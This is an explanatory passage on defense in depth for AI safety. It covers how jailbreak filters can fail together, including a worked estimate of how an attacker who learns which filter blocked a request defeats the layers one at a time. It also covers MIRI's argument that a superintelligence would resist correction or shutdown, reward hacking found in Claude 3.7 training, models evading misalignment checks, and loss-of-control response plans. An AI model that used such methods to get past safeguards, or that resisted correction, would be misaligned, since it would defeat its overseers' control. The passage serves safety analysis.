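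Direct measurements of real safety stacks are scarce. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven defenses against jailbreaks, including text filters, a classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. The results for particular pairs of defenses depended on how the researchers labeled the answers, so the experiment didn't settle which kinds of defense fail together. Very high reliability may be impossible to confirm. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. Nobody could run enough tests to check a claim that ten layers fail together once in ten billion times.

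### An attacker who looks for the overlap

A reader of Foom's article on Dung and Mai's work objected that measuring correlation is pointless against an intelligent adversary, who can cause failures to coincide when they normally would not. The article's author accepted the criticism. In the arithmetic above, β describes ordinary traffic, but an attacker who keeps searching until a request defeats both layers has in effect raised β to 1 for that request, and can then reuse it as often as the developer allows.

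The usual reply is that attackers don't know all the defenses and risk setting off an alarm if they try to find out. How much this helps depends on what attackers learn from each failure. Suppose three independent filters each let through one disguise in 100. An attacker who learns only whether a request succeeded would need about a million attempts to get past all three. An attacker who can see which filter stopped each request, and can solve the filters one at a time, would need only about 300. Fable 5's users learned when a classifier had blocked them, which was fair to innocent users but also gave attackers useful information.

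Secrecy therefore helps most when a model is hosted, attempts are limited and someone watches for repeated failures. A novice who loses their account after 20 suspicious requests probably won't find a way to disguise a request so that it gets past every layer. A state can open many accounts and may recruit an employee who knows the defenses. Secrecy gives little protection to an open-weight model, because attackers can study a copy for as long as they like without triggering an alarm. Secrecy may also help less when the adversary is the model itself, since AI systems increasingly write and test the software that is supposed to contain them.

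A better answer to the objection is to choose layers that no single trick can defeat. Ghanem points out that attacks that work on one AI system often work on similar ones, whereas a conventional program that checks for memory errors shares no learned expectations with the model that wrote the code. Such checks cover only the faults their designers specified. A rule that an agent can't transfer money without a bank's approval doesn't depend on recognizing a disguised request, but it doesn't prevent the agent from doing harm in other ways.

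Measuring how correlated the layers' failures are is still useful if the testers behave like attackers. A developer can tell testers exactly how the defenses work and ask them to defeat the whole stack, instead of testing each layer separately and multiplying their failure rates.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Even a good stack fails occasionally, and developers usually learn from the failure. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argue that learning from failure will stop working with superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that current training shapes a system's behavior without reliably giving it the goals its developers want. A superintelligent system with other goals would have reason to resist correction, since being changed or shut down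 would prevent it from achieving them.

On this view, tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter. A system that has no real chance of taking control may behave well because that is its best option, and nobody can safely give it a real chance to see what happens. Developers would therefore have to solve many problems on what MIRI calls the first critical try, when a mistake could cause human extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively, and wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely.

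Repeated small risks are also more serious if failures are irreversible. If each of 20 successive models had a 2 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If failures were reversible, developers could expect to learn from an early one and lower the risk for later models.

If MIRI is right, measures that directly protect people from a hostile superintelligence should be judged only by their chance of failure, not by how gracefully they degrade. Graceful degradation still matters for measures that keep anyone from building such a system. Chip controls, for example, can leak for some time before one developer has enough computing power to build it, which gives governments a chance to notice and respond.

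The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a response framework on this distinction. If recovery is possible, people need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and then rebuild, but if it is impossible, only measures taken beforehand can help. For instance, physical switches that let people cut power to data centers might make recovery possible, though still very costly, in a situation where it would otherwise have been impossible.

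Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cutoffs for accidents, such as trading systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, and compares them to the halts that stop a falling stock market. Against an AI system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher's framework calls for escalating steps, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power grids. The worst of these steps could cause a catastrophe themselves, so Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they know that people can survive it. The framework does not cover how people would detect and verify a loss of control, which they must do to know when to use a cutoff.

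In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a continuous scale, placing scenarios on two axes, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Failures in the middle of the scale do great damage, but people can still contain them, perhaps with great difficulty. Better preparation could change the outcome most in these cases.

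### Catching misalignment and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy that relies on having more than one attempt, and compares it to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The company would train a model as well as it can and then check it for misalignment in many ways, such as examining its internal activity, testing its behavior and monitoring it after release. If a check found a warning sign, researchers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. In an early example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking, and changes to the training partly corrected it.

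The proposal depends on detection being easier than prevention. No single check would be reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that half a dozen good ones could catch any dangerous misalignment in systems of roughly human-expert ability. It also recommends an adversarial test, in which researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them.

Repeating the process weakens it, because a model that finally passes may be one that happens to evade the checks. How serious this is depends on how often training produces misaligned models in the first place. Suppose the checks catch 95 percent of misaligned models, never flag a good one, and the company retrains until a model passes. If m is the share of training runs that produce a misaligned model, the chance that the model that passes is misaligned is

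0.05m / (0.05m + 1 − m)

The chance is about 0.6 percent when m is 10 percent, 31 percent when m is 90 percent, and 83 percent when m is 99 percent. Anthropic and MIRI could agree about how good the checks are and still disagree about whether the strategy is safe, because MIRI thinks training will almost always produce the wrong goals in a superintelligence.

The calculation assumes that retraining neither fixes the underlying cause, as Anthropic hopes it will, nor teaches the model to evade the checks, as Anthropic warns it might. Anthropic thinks excellent checks of many kinds might remain reliable through thousands of rounds of retraining, but with only two or three, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes.

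The checks may also be less independent than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic says several of them work better when a model writes out its reasoning, so those checks would all weaken if that reasoning became uninformative, as it did in Google's accidental experiment. Anthropic also expects the strategy to start failing once models reason much better than people, because the models might then find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. It hopes earlier models will be doing much of the safety research by then. The proposal therefore covers the period before MIRI's first critical try and does not refute MIRI's argument.

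### Response as a layer

The nuclear regulator's definition of defense in depth includes emergency response, which is the least developed layer among AI companies. Mengesha found that the companies' safety policies describe in some detail what would make a company add safeguards or delay a release, but contain little about how it would work with others once harm had begun. The policies also sort dangers into separate categories, although a real incident might fall into more than one, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.

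Response is valuable in a stack because it can work without recognizing a disguised request or a deceptive model. Suppose that when both layers in the earlier example fail, a good response prevents half of the harm. This reduces expected harm as much as lowering their joint failure rate from 2.6 to 1.3 percent would. Adding eight more layers of the same kind would only lower that rate to 2 percent.

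Other fields have standing arrangements for coordinating in an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI companies and governments had no such scale when they argued over Fable 5. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed less to preventing a disaster when they were unsure where the danger point lay. By the same logic, a company that can't predict what others will do in a crisis has less reason to prepare its own response.

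Mengesha proposes a registry in which a panel of independent experts would write scenarios, and each company or agency would file the conditions under which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Reviewers would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond. One country or a few companies could start such a registry without waiting for a global agreement.

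Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone overconfident. Regular drills would expose some of these problems. Response also shares a weakness with the earlier layers, because it can't begin until someone notices that those layers have failed.
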